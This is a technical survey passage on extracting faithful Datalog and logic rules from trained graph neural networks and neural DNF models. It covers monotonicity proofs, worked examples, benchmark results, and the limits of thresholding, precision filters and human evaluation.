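*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a family of graph neural networks (GNNs) and proved that each network is equivalent to a finite set of Datalog rules, or faithful to it in the sense used above. A GNN updates the vector of each thing using the vectors of the things linked to it. The networks in this family have no rule templates or other rule-like parts in their design. For some trained networks, a laptop can print the full set of equivalent rules within an hour.

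### From facts to vectors and back

Suppose the data describe people using three one-place predicates: fever, flu and needsTest. Each person becomes a node with a vector of three entries, one per predicate. An entry is 1 if the data contain the corresponding fact and 0 otherwise. Alice, who has a fever, starts as (1, 0, 0), and Bob, who has flu, starts as (0, 1, 0). The fact contact(alice, bob) becomes a link from Alice's node to Bob's.

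Training doesn't change these starting vectors, and they contain no information about names. The same network can therefore make predictions about people who were not in its training data.

The network then updates the vectors in layers. In each layer, every node combines the vectors of its neighbours, usually by adding them up, and mixes the result with its own vector:

```
new vector = σ( A · own vector + B · combined neighbours + b )
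```

A and B are matrices of trained weights, with a separate B for each kind of link, and b is a list of trained constants called biases. The activation function σ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. With two layers, facts up to two links away can affect a node. After the last layer, every entry that reaches the prediction threshold becomes a predicted fact.

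So far, the network can only predict one-place facts, because its output consists of entries in the nodes' vectors. To predict relations, the 2022 design adds nodes for every pair of things that already share a fact. This design still cannot express the grandparent rule. Abe and Lisa each share a fact with Homer but not with each other, so their pair has no node where the network could store grandparentOf(abe, lisa).

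### Why extra facts never remove a conclusion

Tena Cucala and colleagues impose three restrictions. The weights in A and B can't be negative, although the biases can. The activation function and the final threshold must never turn a larger input into a smaller output. Each node takes the entry-by-entry maximum over its neighbours instead of the sum.

Adding a fact to the data changes a 0 to a 1 or adds nodes and links. Neither change can lower the maximum over the neighbours. Since the weights are non-negative and the activation function is non-decreasing, no entry in the next layer or any later layer falls either. A score that reached the threshold before the addition therefore still reaches it. Datalog behaves in the same way, since a new fact can't stop a rule from applying.

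In Neural LP, replacing Carol with Bob throughout the data could remove a conclusion. Taking the maximum also prevents this, because merging two neighbours doesn't lower the largest value among them.

These two properties simplify the soundness test from the first section, which runs the network on a rule's body alone. Since merging constants can't remove a conclusion, the test needs only one run, with a different constant for each variable, instead of a run for each way the variables could share constants.

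Getting a complete set of rules also requires limiting the candidates. When the network takes the maximum over neighbours, a single neighbour is enough to account for each entry and each kind of link, so a rule only has to mention a fixed maximum number of neighbours. The rule bodies are also tree-shaped, with branches that start from the things in the head and never meet again. There are finitely many such rules, and by the theorem, those that pass the test together derive exactly what the network predicts.

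Conversely, *From monotonic graph neural networks to datalog and back* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an equivalent network from any set of tree-shaped rules with one-place conclusions and no inequalities.

### A one-layer example

Suppose that training has produced this score for needsTest, where y ranges over the people x has been in contact with:

```
score(x) = ReLU( 0.6 · fever(x) + 0.5 · max flu(y) − 0.1 )
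```

All other weights are 0, and the prediction threshold is 0.8. For a network with three predicates and one kind of link, the theorem allows 5,832 possible bodies for each conclusion. Most of them contain conditions that can't affect the score, such as flu(x), which has a weight of 0. Leaving these out reduces the list to six:

| Body | Score of x | Reaches 0.8? |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0 | No |
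| fever(x) | 0.5 | No |
| contact(x, y) | 0 | No |
| fever(x) ∧ contact(x, y) | 0.5 | No |
| contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y) | 0.4 | No |
| fever(x) ∧ contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y) | 1.0 | Yes |

The extraction program therefore prints one rule:

```
needsTest(x) ← fever(x) ∧ contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y)
```

It is complete, since nobody without a fever can score more than 0.4 and nobody without an infected contact can score more than 0.5.

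The rule depends on the prediction threshold as well as the weights. At a threshold of 0.45, a fever alone would be enough, and the program would print needsTest(x) ← fever(x) instead. The program uses no separate extraction threshold, because it prints only rules that pass the soundness test.

### Counting up to a limit

If the network adds up its neighbours instead of taking the maximum, two infected contacts are enough without a fever, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. The equivalent program needs a second rule:

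```
needsTest(x) ← contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y) ∧ contact(x, z) ∧ flu(z) ∧ y ≠ z
```

Without the inequality, y and z could be the same person, who would contribute only enough for a score of 0.4.

*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) proves that networks of this kind also have equivalent Datalog programs, if the rules can contain inequalities. As with DRUM, the rules only need to count up to the threshold. Once two infected contacts push the score above 0.8, a third can't change the prediction, so the network would make the same predictions if it summed only the few largest values.

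The number of values needed in the last layer is at most

```
C = ⌈ (β − b) / (w · ε) ⌉
```

where b is the smallest bias, w the smallest non-zero weight and ε the smallest positive value that a neighbour's entry can have. β is the smallest whole number that the activation function maps to at least the threshold. In the example, (1 + 0.1) / (0.5 · 1) = 2.2, which rounds up to 3. Two contacts would do, but a limit that is too high only adds redundant rules.

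In deeper networks, ε is harder to find because an entry in a middle layer can have infinitely many possible values. The proof shows that only finitely many of them lie below any given number, so there is a smallest positive one, and the 2026 paper provides an algorithm that finds it. The argument requires an activation function with no upper limit, such as ReLU, so it does not apply to the sigmoid function, which never exceeds 1.

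This proves that a translation exists but isn't a practical way to obtain one. The number of candidate rules grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers, and each candidate may need a very large number of test runs, one for each way its variables can share constants. Tena Cucala and colleagues describe the procedure for sums as mainly of theoretical interest and extract full programs only from networks that take the maximum.

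### A rule for a single prediction

Explaining one prediction at a time is much easier, and it also works for networks that use sums. Replacing every name in the dataset with a variable and using the whole dataset as the body always gives a sound rule, but one too long to be useful.

The 2026 algorithm instead works backwards from the predicted fact, layer by layer, and keeps only the neighbours and entries that contributed to the score. Suppose Alice has a fever and has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. In the network that adds, the algorithm first produces a rule with all of these conditions:

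```
needsTest(x) ← fever(x) ∧ contact(x, y) ∧ flu(y) ∧
               contact(x, z) ∧ flu(z) ∧ y ≠ z
```

It then starts again with an empty body and adds conditions back, the most important first, until the rule passes the soundness test. The paper gives two ways to estimate importance, and both would put the fever first here, so the final rule requires a fever and one infected contact. This rule correctly explains the prediction, but a reader might wrongly conclude that Alice wouldn't need a test if she had no fever, when her two infected contacts would have been enough.

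### Accuracy and number of rules

Tena Cucala and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the 12 benchmarks that others had used to test Neural LP and DRUM. The unrestricted network in the table has the same design as the network that adds, except that its weights can be negative. The last two columns are for the network that takes the maximum. The second-to-last column gives the median number of conditions in the rules for ten arbitrary predictions.

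| Benchmark | F1, unrestricted | F1, sum | F1, maximum | Conditions per explanation | Rules in the full program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 v1 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 7 | Not finished |
| FB15K-237 v2 | 65.5 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 4 | Not finished |
| FB15K-237 v3 | 83.1 | 81.4 | 73.1 | 6 | Not finished |
| FB15K-237 v4 | 64.8 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 12 | Not finished |
| NELL-995 v1 | 30.0 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 1 | Not finished |
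| NELL-995 v2 | 58.4 | 66.8 | 59.2 | 4 | Not finished |
| NELL-995 v3 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 4 | 142 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 62.8 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 4 | Not finished |
| WN18RR v1 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 92.7 | 1 | 2,340 |
| WN18RR v2 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 91.3 | 1 | 11,843 |
| WN18RR v3 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 1 | Not finished |
| WN18RR v4 | 89.4 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 1 | 5,693 |

Both restricted networks had a higher F1 score than the unrestricted one on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, so the restrictions don't seem to harm accuracy on this kind of task. But they slowed training on most benchmarks. On FB15K-237 v3, the network that adds took about nine hours to train, compared with about five minutes for the unrestricted one.

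Two of the results should be read with caution. On NELL-995 v3, the restricted networks have higher F1 scores than the unrestricted network, but they classified only 44% and 46% of the test facts correctly, compared with 66% for the unrestricted network. Their precision and recall imply that they accepted at least 95% of the false facts. On NELL-995 v1, the lead is very large, but scores on this small benchmark vary a lot between papers. For example, DRUM has an F1 score of 30.3 in this comparison, while Wang and colleagues measured 85.4.

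The 2022 experiments used only the maximum and had much lower recall, for example 32.7% on FB15K-237 v1. Tena Cucala and colleagues attributed the low recall to the lack of nodes for pairs that share no fact. When they chose test facts only from pairs that did share one, recall rose to 74.0%. But the 2026 paper reports 58.0% recall for the same kind of network on the ordinary version of the benchmark. Either the test facts were different or the missing pairs explain only part of the low recall.

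Finding rules for ten predictions took 10 to 21 seconds on a laptop. Extracting the full program took 1 to 55 minutes on four benchmarks and was still running after 12 hours on the other eight.

The 2022 paper also applied the soundness test to rules from AnyBURL, the program that samples paths from the data. The results show that agreement on a test set would have greatly overstated how closely the network follows the rules. Of the 2,812 rules AnyBURL produced on FB15K-237 v1, 1,371 derived only facts that the network also predicted on the test data, though this count includes any rules whose conditions never held. Only 252 of the 2,812 were tree-shaped, and 72 of those were sound on every dataset.

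### What happens without the restrictions

Suppose the network that adds also has a weight of −0.1 for every vaccinated contact. Someone with a fever and one infected contact scores 1.0, but three vaccinated contacts reduce this to 0.7, and the network no longer predicts needsTest. Enough vaccinated contacts will bring any rule body's score below the threshold, so no Datalog rule for needsTest is sound for this network.

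Morris and colleagues found this problem in relational graph convolutional networks (R-GCNs), the popular networks from the first section for which no Datalog rule was sound. R-GCNs add up the values from each node's neighbours and allow negative weights. After ordinary training, extra facts could affect every output without limit.

One remedy is to train a network without negative weights. Morris and colleagues extracted sound rules from such networks but found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of sound rules, whereas the 2026 experiments showed hardly any loss. The difference may be due to the data, because Morris and colleagues also tested rules with exceptions. A network without negative weights can't learn "needs a test unless vaccinated", because adding the fact that someone is vaccinated would have to remove a conclusion.

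Non-negative weights aren't enough if the network averages over each node's neighbours. If Alice has a fever and Bob is the only one of her three contacts with flu, the average is 1/3 and her score is 0.6 + 0.17 − 0.1 = 0.67. If Bob were her only contact, her score would be 1.0, so adding healthy contacts can cancel the prediction. Sound rules for such networks have a very restricted form, and Morris and Horrocks found almost none on three of their datasets. One of the three was data to which other researchers had added the consequences of Datalog rules. On a Freebase benchmark, Morris and Horrocks found an average of 29 sound rules with no conditions.

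*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) addresses the problem of predicting relations between two things that share no fact. The networks compute a vector for each thing and use a scoring function to predict relations from the two vectors. If both steps are suitably restricted, adding facts still never removes a conclusion. The trained networks performed well and yielded many sound rules. Some classes of these networks have equivalent Datalog programs.

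The grandparent rule probably remains difficult. If the vectors start from the facts alone, Abe's vector can encode that he has a grandchild and Lisa's that she has a grandparent, but the vectors can't encode that Homer is the link in both cases. The network would then predict that every grandparent is a grandparent of every grandchild.

### Is the exact rule set too long to check?

Reading the 11,843 rules for WN18RR v2 at one per minute would take 197 hours, or about five working weeks. The 142 rules for NELL-995 v3 would take less than two and a half hours, but they describe the network that accepted nearly every false fact. There are probably so few because a network that accepts almost everything needs only a few very general rules.

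Most of the rules in a full program may hardly matter in practice. In 2022, Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only the rules with one or two conditions, leaving out any that followed from another rule. Using these rules instead of the network left precision largely unchanged and lowered recall by an average of 1.6%. The rules from NELL-995 included sensible ones, such as "an athlete who led a team played for that team". For WN18RR v1, the 22 extracted rules found 61.7% of the true facts, compared with 62.8% for the network. The full program for the network trained on that dataset in 2026 has 2,340 rules, about a hundred times as many.

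However, there can be many short rules. For FB15K-237 v4, there were 8,464 rules with one condition and 82,003 with two. Reading this incomplete list at the same speed would take about nine months of full-time work.

The full list of rules is useful even if no one reads all of it. The soundness test can check whether the network follows a particular rule without extracting anything. Checking whether the network ever uses a forbidden condition requires the complete program, but a computer can search it. Tena Cucala and colleagues mention credit applications as a possible use. A bank could search the full program for rules that approve a loan without requiring any income, whereas a list of short rules could omit such a rule. This search isn't yet possible for the eight networks whose extraction didn't finish.

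## Checking an extracted rule against data and with human judges

Reading every rule that a graph network follows can take weeks. Several groups instead print a short list of rules and test each one, usually against known facts and occasionally by asking people. These tests can catch false rules, but they rarely show whether the network follows the rules that pass.

### Many candidates from one row of weights

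*Learning First-Order Rules with Differentiable Logic Program Semantics* introduces DFOL, short for "differentiable first-order rule learner". DFOL trains a table of weights with one row per rule and one column per possible condition. Training pushes the weights in each row to add up to 1, and a row's score is

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − 1)))
```

where s is the total weight of the conditions that hold and γ controls how sharply the score rises.

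If a rule's conditions are equally important, each has a weight of 0.5 when there are two and 0.25 when there are four. No single threshold suits both rules, since a threshold of 0.3 would remove every condition of the longer one. DFOL therefore tries 21 thresholds on each row, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and each time keeps the conditions with weights above the threshold.

Suppose one row for grandparentOf(x, y) gives 0.40 to parentOf(x, z), 0.40 to parentOf(z, y) and 0.20 to livesWith(x, y). Thresholds up to 0.15 keep all three conditions, thresholds from 0.20 to 0.35 keep the two parentOf conditions, and higher thresholds keep none. The row therefore produces two candidate rules.

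DFOL then filters the candidates by their precision on the known facts, n_r/n_b, where n_b is the number of cases that satisfy a rule's body and n_r the number that also satisfy its head. Here are made-up counts for the two candidates:

| Body of the rule | n_b | n_r | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| parentOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| parentOf(x, z) ∧ parentOf(z, y) ∧ livesWith(x, y) | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |

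For small, complete datasets, DFOL accepts only rules with a precision of 1, so it would reject the correct grandparent rule because two grandparents are missing from the records. For larger knowledge bases, which are incomplete, the cutoff is 0.3. Both rules would pass, but so would rules whose conclusions are missing from the data 70% of the time. Precision also does not reflect the amount of evidence, since 1 out of 1 scores the same as 1,000 out of 1,000. The paper therefore lists n_r and n_b beside each rule for the knowledge bases.

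The grandparent rule is true and has a good precision of 0.8, but it misdescribes the row it came from. If x is y's grandparent but lives elsewhere, the conditions that hold have a total weight of 0.8, and with γ = 10 the row's score is 0.12. If they live together, the score is 0.5. The row's score therefore reaches a prediction threshold of 0.5 only for grandparents who live with their grandchildren.

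This doesn't matter if one discards the network and uses the rules, as the DFOL experiments do. In those experiments, "accuracy" means the share of true test facts that the rules derive. On the "isa" relation in the medical dataset UMLS, DFOL's rules derived 91.5% of those facts, compared with 63.8% for Neural LP. This score doesn't penalise false conclusions, so the precision filter is the main protection against rules that are too broad.

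The filter is only as good as the data. In one experiment, the DFOL team gave every training example for "less than" the wrong label. With the precision cutoff at 1, DFOL learned these rules:

```
lessThan(x, y) ← succ(y, x)
lessThan(x, y) ← lessThan(x, z) ∧ lessThan(z, y)
```

Since succ(y, x) means that x comes directly after y, the rules define "greater than". They fit the mislabelled data perfectly.

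### Turning weights into conditions

*pix2rule* (Cingillioglu and Russo, 2021) describes a network with one layer of "and" nodes followed by one layer of "or" nodes. A formula of this shape is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), so later papers call such networks neural DNF models. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and a node can negate an input by giving it a negative weight.

A node adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, then applies tanh, which squeezes the result to between −1 and 1. For an "and" node, the bias is the largest weight minus the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The sum that enters tanh then simplifies to

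```
largest weight − 2 × (total weight of the conditions that fail)
```

The node is true when this value is positive, which is always the case if every condition holds. Unlike an ordinary "and", the node can also be true when some conditions fail, as long as the total weight of the failed conditions is less than half the largest weight.

To get ordinary rules, Cingillioglu and Russo first prune the network by setting weights to 0 wherever this hardly affects performance. They then pick a threshold, also by its effect on performance, and change every weight above it to 6 or −6. With equal weights, a single failed condition gives 6 − 12 = −6, so the node behaves like an ordinary "and". Finally, they prune again to remove weights that the threshold wrongly enlarged.

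They tested this on graphs, where the network had to detect certain patterns of links, and on pictures of coloured shapes. The table gives median accuracy for some of the tests. "Noise" means they randomly flipped some of the training facts.

| Task | Trained weights | After pruning and thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graphs, no noise | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Medium graphs, 30% noise | 0.89 | 0.99 |
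| Hard graphs, 30% noise | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Pictures, "between" task, 5,000 examples | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Pictures, "XOccurs" task, 5,000 examples | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Thresholding greatly improved the model on the medium graphs. Cingillioglu and Russo think this is because they used noise-free validation data to choose which weights to remove. But if the rules are right in 99% of cases and the network in 89%, the two must disagree in at least 10% of cases, so the rules describe the patterns in the graphs much better than they describe the network.

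On the XOccurs pictures, the rules were about as accurate as random guessing. The network had learned to recognise the pattern, but thresholding destroyed what it had learned.

### Two hundred kinds of bird

Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, applied the method to a dataset of 200 bird species, using attributes such as bill or crown colour as inputs. Each bird belongs to exactly one species, so during training they added a layer that switches off every species prediction if the network predicts more than one.

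The score in the next table is 1 if the program outputs only the right species, and 1/2 if it outputs the right species and one other. The team also retrained the weights that remained after pruning, before thresholding them.

| Number of species | Trained network | After pruning and retraining | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.636 |
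| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.632 |
| 200 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.225 |

Thresholding caused nearly all of the damage. The team believes thresholded rules can't distinguish so many species, so the rules often match several at once or none.

The network's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the test birds had the same descriptions as the training birds. The team had given all birds of a species the same attributes to clean up inconsistent labels. An ordinary neural network and a decision tree also scored 1.000 at every size.

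Even a perfect score for the rules says little about birds in general. With only three species of albatross, the program printed this rule:

```
laysan_albatross ← has_crown_colour_white
```

It works for telling those three species apart, but plenty of other birds have white crowns.

The same method lost much less performance on reports about space shuttle problems, where several labels can apply to one report. With three labels, the network had an F1 score of 0.745 and the rules 0.754. With 22 labels, both scored 0.094 while an ordinary neural network reached 0.545, so the rules matched a network that had learned very little.

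### Why a single threshold fails

*Neural DNF-MT* (2025) points out that the weights in an "and" node measure how important each condition is, and that thresholding ignores the differences between them. The paper also considers a stricter node whose bias uses the smallest weight instead of the largest. A single failed condition then always makes the node false, as in ordinary logic, but such nodes are harder to train.

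In 2025, Baugh and colleagues gave an example of a node that no threshold can translate. Ignoring minus signs, its weights are 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2. Suppose that the node decides who needs a test, that fever and contact have weights of 6, and that cough, headache and tiredness have weights of 2:

| Conditions that fail | Sum entering tanh | Node |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | True |
| One of the three minor symptoms | 6 − 4 = 2 | True |
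| Two of the three minor symptoms | 6 − 8 = −2 | False |
| Fever or contact | 6 − 12 = −6 | False |

The node requires fever, contact and at least two of the three minor symptoms. A threshold below 2 keeps all five conditions, so the rule misses patients who have only two minor symptoms. A threshold between 2 and 6 keeps only fever and contact, so the rule also covers patients with no minor symptoms.

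Baugh and colleagues instead split the node into several rules. They look for every largest set of conditions whose total weight is less than half the largest weight, and write one rule that leaves out each set. Here half the largest weight is 3, so a rule can leave out one minor symptom but not two:

```
needsTest(x) ← fever(x) ∧ contact(x) ∧ cough(x) ∧ headache(x)
needsTest(x) ← fever(x) ∧ contact(x) ∧ cough(x) ∧ tired(x)
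needsTest(x) ← fever(x) ∧ contact(x) ∧ headache(x) ∧ tired(x)
```

They prove that such rules agree with the node for every combination of true and false inputs. The table shows how much F1 the extracted program lost compared with the trained network on five of the ten datasets:

| Dataset | Loss from thresholding | Loss from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
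| Fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Cars | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Forest cover | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Forest cover was the only dataset where splitting did worse. This may be because its inputs come from another small neural network and needn't be exactly 1 or −1, so the proof doesn't apply. Splitting can also be slow because its running time grows exponentially with the number of conditions in a node.

The proof covers only the "and" nodes. The "or" nodes receive the outputs of the "and" nodes, which can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the team still translates them with a threshold. In one of their examples, an "or" node has weights of 3.43 and 1.28 and a bias of 1.28. For one input, the two "and" nodes have outputs of −0.52 and 0.54:

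```
3.43 × (−0.52) + 1.28 × 0.54 + 1.28 =  0.19   (true)
3.43 × (−1)    + 1.28 × 1    + 1.28 = −0.87   (false)
```

The first line shows what the network computes. The second rounds both outputs to the nearest truth value, as a logical rule must, and this changes the answer. The whole program can therefore be unfaithful even if every "and" node is translated exactly.

### Rounding without changing the answer

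Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, avoid this problem by changing how the network computes "and" and "or". The designer writes a formula with choices in it. For example, [a, b] ∧ c means that training must pick either a or b and combine it with c. The network replaces the choice [a, b] with

```
(w₁ ∧ a) ∨ (w₂ ∧ b)
```

where w₁ and w₂ are weights between 0 and 1. Bizzaro and Daniele compute the weights so that exactly one of them is above 0.5. To read the formula, one keeps the option with that weight.

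They compute "and" as a minimum, "or" as a maximum and "not" as 1 minus the value, so rounding the inputs and weights to 0 or 1 first gives the same answer as rounding the result at the end, provided that no value is exactly 0.5. The extracted formula therefore gives the same answer as the network on every input, which makes it faithful in the sense used for Datalog rules.

Multiplication doesn't have this property. Suppose w₁ = 0.6, a = 0.7, w₂ = 0.4 and b = 0. The product of w₁ and a is 0.42, which rounds to false. But w₁ and a each round to true, so the extracted formula gives true. With the minimum, the network's value is 0.6, which rounds to true and matches the formula.

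Bizzaro and Daniele compared their system on 12 datasets with MLLP, a similar network that uses multiplication. MLLP had an average F1 of 0.87, and the rules extracted from it had 0.84. Their own system had 0.85 both before and after extraction.

Results on individual datasets sometimes differ greatly from the averages. Extraction lowered MLLP's score from 0.83 to 0.74 on a chess dataset but raised it from 0.69 to 0.75 on a bank marketing dataset. A faithful formula also isn't always the most accurate one. Bizzaro and Daniele's system scored 0.69 on chess, below MLLP's extracted rules, and also did worse than those rules on a dataset of letters. The chess and letters datasets have 18 and 26 classes, and Bizzaro and Daniele suspect that their way of handling many classes is not ideal.

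Bizzaro and Daniele also tested the systems on pictures of finished tic-tac-toe games. Each system had to learn to recognise the symbols and work out when X has won, using only the final result as a training signal. A differentiable logic network, which learns which logic gate to put at each node, scored 0.96 during normal operation. Its score fell to 0.37 once they made its gates discrete.

The best version of the paper's own system scored 0.97, and the formula extracted from it scored 0.99. The formula probably did better because it was tested on the true symbols on the board, so mistakes in reading the pictures didn't affect its score. Only four of 30 runs produced the correct formula, which lists the eight winning lines. A score of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a system has found the right definition of winning.

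### Testing on examples that training didn't use

A rule can fit the training data by chance, so a better test uses examples that were held back during training. Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026), in *XLOG*, describe a logic programming system that runs on graphics processors and includes such a test. XLOG can learn rules by gradient descent, but it doesn't add a learned rule to the program until the rule has passed a series of checks. The rule must:

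- derive every positive training example,
- derive no negative training example,
- pass an audit of the new facts it derives,
- leave all protected facts in place,
- reach a minimum F1 score on held-out data, and
- use only relations whose types are known.

Two further checks test the rule on held-out positive and negative examples. If the user hasn't supplied held-out examples, or if training hasn't settled on a solution, XLOG skips all of these checks and passes the rule to a person for review. XLOG also reports other candidate rules that explain the data, but these don't block a rule.

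If even one training label is wrong, a correct rule will fail the requirement to derive every positive training example and no negative one. Under DFOL's cutoff of 0.3, a correct rule can pass despite such errors, but many more bad rules pass too.

Dubrovin and colleagues call this part of XLOG a beta subsystem and warn that its results depend on how the learning rate changes during training. They didn't run it on their main benchmark, so there is no evidence yet of how many bad rules the checks catch.

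XLOG was also tested with a different selection method, which ranks candidate rules by their scores on held-out data and ignores their training weights. This method can return no rule if the evidence is too weak. Ignoring the weights helps avoid rules that fit the training data by coincidence, but the accepted rule may not be the one given the most weight in training.

The task was to learn from surveillance videos when two people are meeting. Meetings rarely start or end, so the choice of score matters. If 10 of 30,000 rows are positive, a rule that never applies is right 99.97% of the time. Dubrovin and colleagues therefore used F1, which is 0 for such a rule. They also shuffled the labels 1,000 times and required each rule to beat a score that the best candidate reached in only 5% of the shuffles.

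XLOG produced the same rule in all ten rounds of training and testing: a meeting starts when two people are both active and close together. The F1 score was 0.733. But the dataset contained duplicate videos, and different clips of the same scene could appear in both the training and the test data. When Dubrovin and colleagues removed the duplicates and kept all clips of each scene in either the training or the test data, the score fell to 0.

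The reason was that 1,323 of the 1,812 positive frames came from one group of related scenes. A rule that explained those frames matched none of the other 489. Dubrovin and colleagues conclude that the cleaned dataset has too few meetings to show whether the task is learnable. The first result had looked convincing, with one simple rule, a held-out test and a check against chance, but the held-out clips were not independent of the training clips.

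### Two students read the rules

Data can't settle whether a rule makes sense to a person. Sadeghian and colleagues asked two computer science students to judge rules from Neural LP and DRUM. The rules were about family relationships and had at most two conditions. The students didn't know which system had produced which rules. They went down each list, starting with the rule that the system had ranked highest, and marked the first one they thought was wrong. The table gives the number of correct rules before that point:

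| Conclusion of the rules | Neural LP | DRUM |
|---|---|---|
| Father | 2 | 5 |
| Sister | 3 | 10 |
| Uncle | 6 | 6 |

DRUM did better for fathers and sisters and equally well for uncles. This fits the argument that Neural LP produces false rules by mixing the conditions of correct ones. But the study is tiny, and the paper gives only one number per list, so readers can't tell how often the students disagreed.

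The measure also depends heavily on where the first mistake appears. A list whose third rule is wrong scores 2, even if the next 50 are correct. The measure still suits a reader who starts at the top and wants to know how soon the list becomes unreliable.

The paper doesn't define what counts as wrong. A rule that a child's mother and father are husband and wife is usually true, but not always, and two careful readers could judge it differently. DRUM's rules also have a notation problem. Here is one of its top three rules for wives, as printed:

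```
wife(C, A) ← mother(A, B) ∧ father(C, B)
```

If mother(A, B) means that A is the mother of B, this rule makes the father the wife. Reading every relation in reverse doesn't help, because B would then be both a mother and a father. The names in the conclusion are presumably reversed. If the students saw rules in this form, they had to guess what some of them meant.

The students also judged only whether the rules were true of families, not whether they described the models. Ten true rules would score 10 even if they explained few of DRUM's predictions.

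### Rule length as a substitute for readers

Most of the other papers measure readability without human judges. In the bird study, Baugh and colleagues used the average and maximum number of conditions per rule. The 2025 paper on splitting nodes also counts rules. For a diabetes dataset, Baugh and colleagues extracted an average of 28 rules, which a person could read in a few minutes, while a decision tree had about 31,000 branches.

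Bizzaro and Daniele also compared the length of their formulas and MLLP's rules. For the bank marketing data, MLLP produced an average of 119 rules with about six conditions each, and their system produced 14 with about five. For tic-tac-toe, MLLP produced eight rules of three conditions each, the same size as the correct formula, and their system produced 12 rules.

Length is a reasonable measure of reading time, but scoring translations by length can favor a bad one. For the node that decides who needs a test, the exact translation has three rules with four conditions each. The single rule "fever and contact" is much shorter, but it is wrong about every patient who has both but fewer than two minor symptoms. The rule about white crowns has only one condition, but it would mislead anyone who applied it outside the three species.

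Counting a rule's conditions also can't show whether people find short rules more believable, or whether they should. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested how well people understood a logic program, but not whether the program matched a neural network.

A more direct test would give people the printed rules and a new case, ask them to predict the network's output, and compare their answers with it. None of the papers in this section reports such a test. It could reveal errors that neither precision nor a plausibility rating would catch. For example, a careful reader of the five-condition rule for testing patients would predict that someone with a fever, a contact, a cough and a headache but no tiredness doesn't need a test, while the network would predict that they do.

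## What the translation loses in each system

In systems that store predicates as vectors, a printed rule usually omits how far each learned vector lies from the vector for the predicate name printed in its place. A reader needs these distances to predict the network's output from the rule.

### How far a printed word can be off

Suppose a condition of a rule has the learned vector p. The program prints the known word nearest to p, w, which is at an angle δ from p. The match threshold t is a cosine, so a fact with the vector f matches if the angle between f and p is less than θ, where cos θ = t.

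A reader with a public file of word vectors can work out the angle between f and w, but not the angle between f and p. By the triangle inequality, the two angles differ by at most δ:

```
angle(f, w) − δ  ≤  angle(f, p)  ≤  angle(f, w) + δ
```

If f lies within θ − δ of w, it must match. If it lies more than θ + δ away, it cannot. For facts in between, the answer depends on which side of w the vector p lies, and the printed rule doesn't show that. Expressed as similarities to w, the two limits are:

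```
match certain above:      t·cos δ + √(1 − t²)·sin δ
match impossible below:   t·cos δ − √(1 − t²)·sin δ
```

With a threshold of 0.6, θ is about 53°. If δ is 20°, the limits are 33° and 73°. A similarity to w above 0.84 then guarantees a match, and one below 0.29 rules it out. Between these values, the reader can't tell whether there is a match.

| Angle δ between vector and word | Match certain above | Match impossible below |
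|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5° | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 10° | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 20° | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 40° | 0.97 | −0.05 |

Within the undecided range, a less similar word can match while a more similar one fails. Suppose the vectors lie in a plane, with "person" at 0°, the learned vector at 20°, "mayor" at 70° and "pupil" at −40°. "Pupil" has a similarity of 0.77 to "person", and "mayor" has only 0.34. But the learned vector is 50° from "mayor" and 60° from "pupil", so "mayor" matches with a similarity to it of 0.64 and "pupil" fails with 0.50.

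A stricter threshold makes the printed word less informative. At a threshold of 0.9 and the same 20°, only words whose similarity to the printed word is above 0.995 are certain to match. If δ is larger than θ, the printed word itself fails the condition. Since w is the nearest known word, every other known word fails too, and the rule can never apply.

These limits are worst cases, and in 300 dimensions most facts are easier to classify. If p had drifted from w in a random direction, a fact's similarity to p would be about cos δ times its similarity to w. With δ at 20°, the condition would behave as if it had the vector w and a threshold of 0.6/0.94 = 0.64, and only facts whose similarity to w is between about 0.61 and 0.67 would remain doubtful. But training moves vectors towards the facts in the examples, not in random directions, so words that resemble those facts may match at much lower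 similarities to w.

### What the angle or the runner-up names would add

Cetoli prints one relation threshold as 0.63631916 but doesn't give the angle between any learned vector and its word, or explain how the program chose the words. If the vector this threshold applies to were one degree from its word, the two limits would lie more than 0.01 on either side of the threshold, and its last six digits would be useless to a reader.

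Printing δ would give the reader both limits without access to the trained network. It would also show which conditions learned nothing, which the printed word alone can't do because even a random vector has a nearest word. If the two million word vectors that fractalego/dgt uses pointed in random directions, the nearest one to a new random vector would typically be about 73° away. The program would still print that word, although at a threshold of 0.6 the condition could not match any word on the list.

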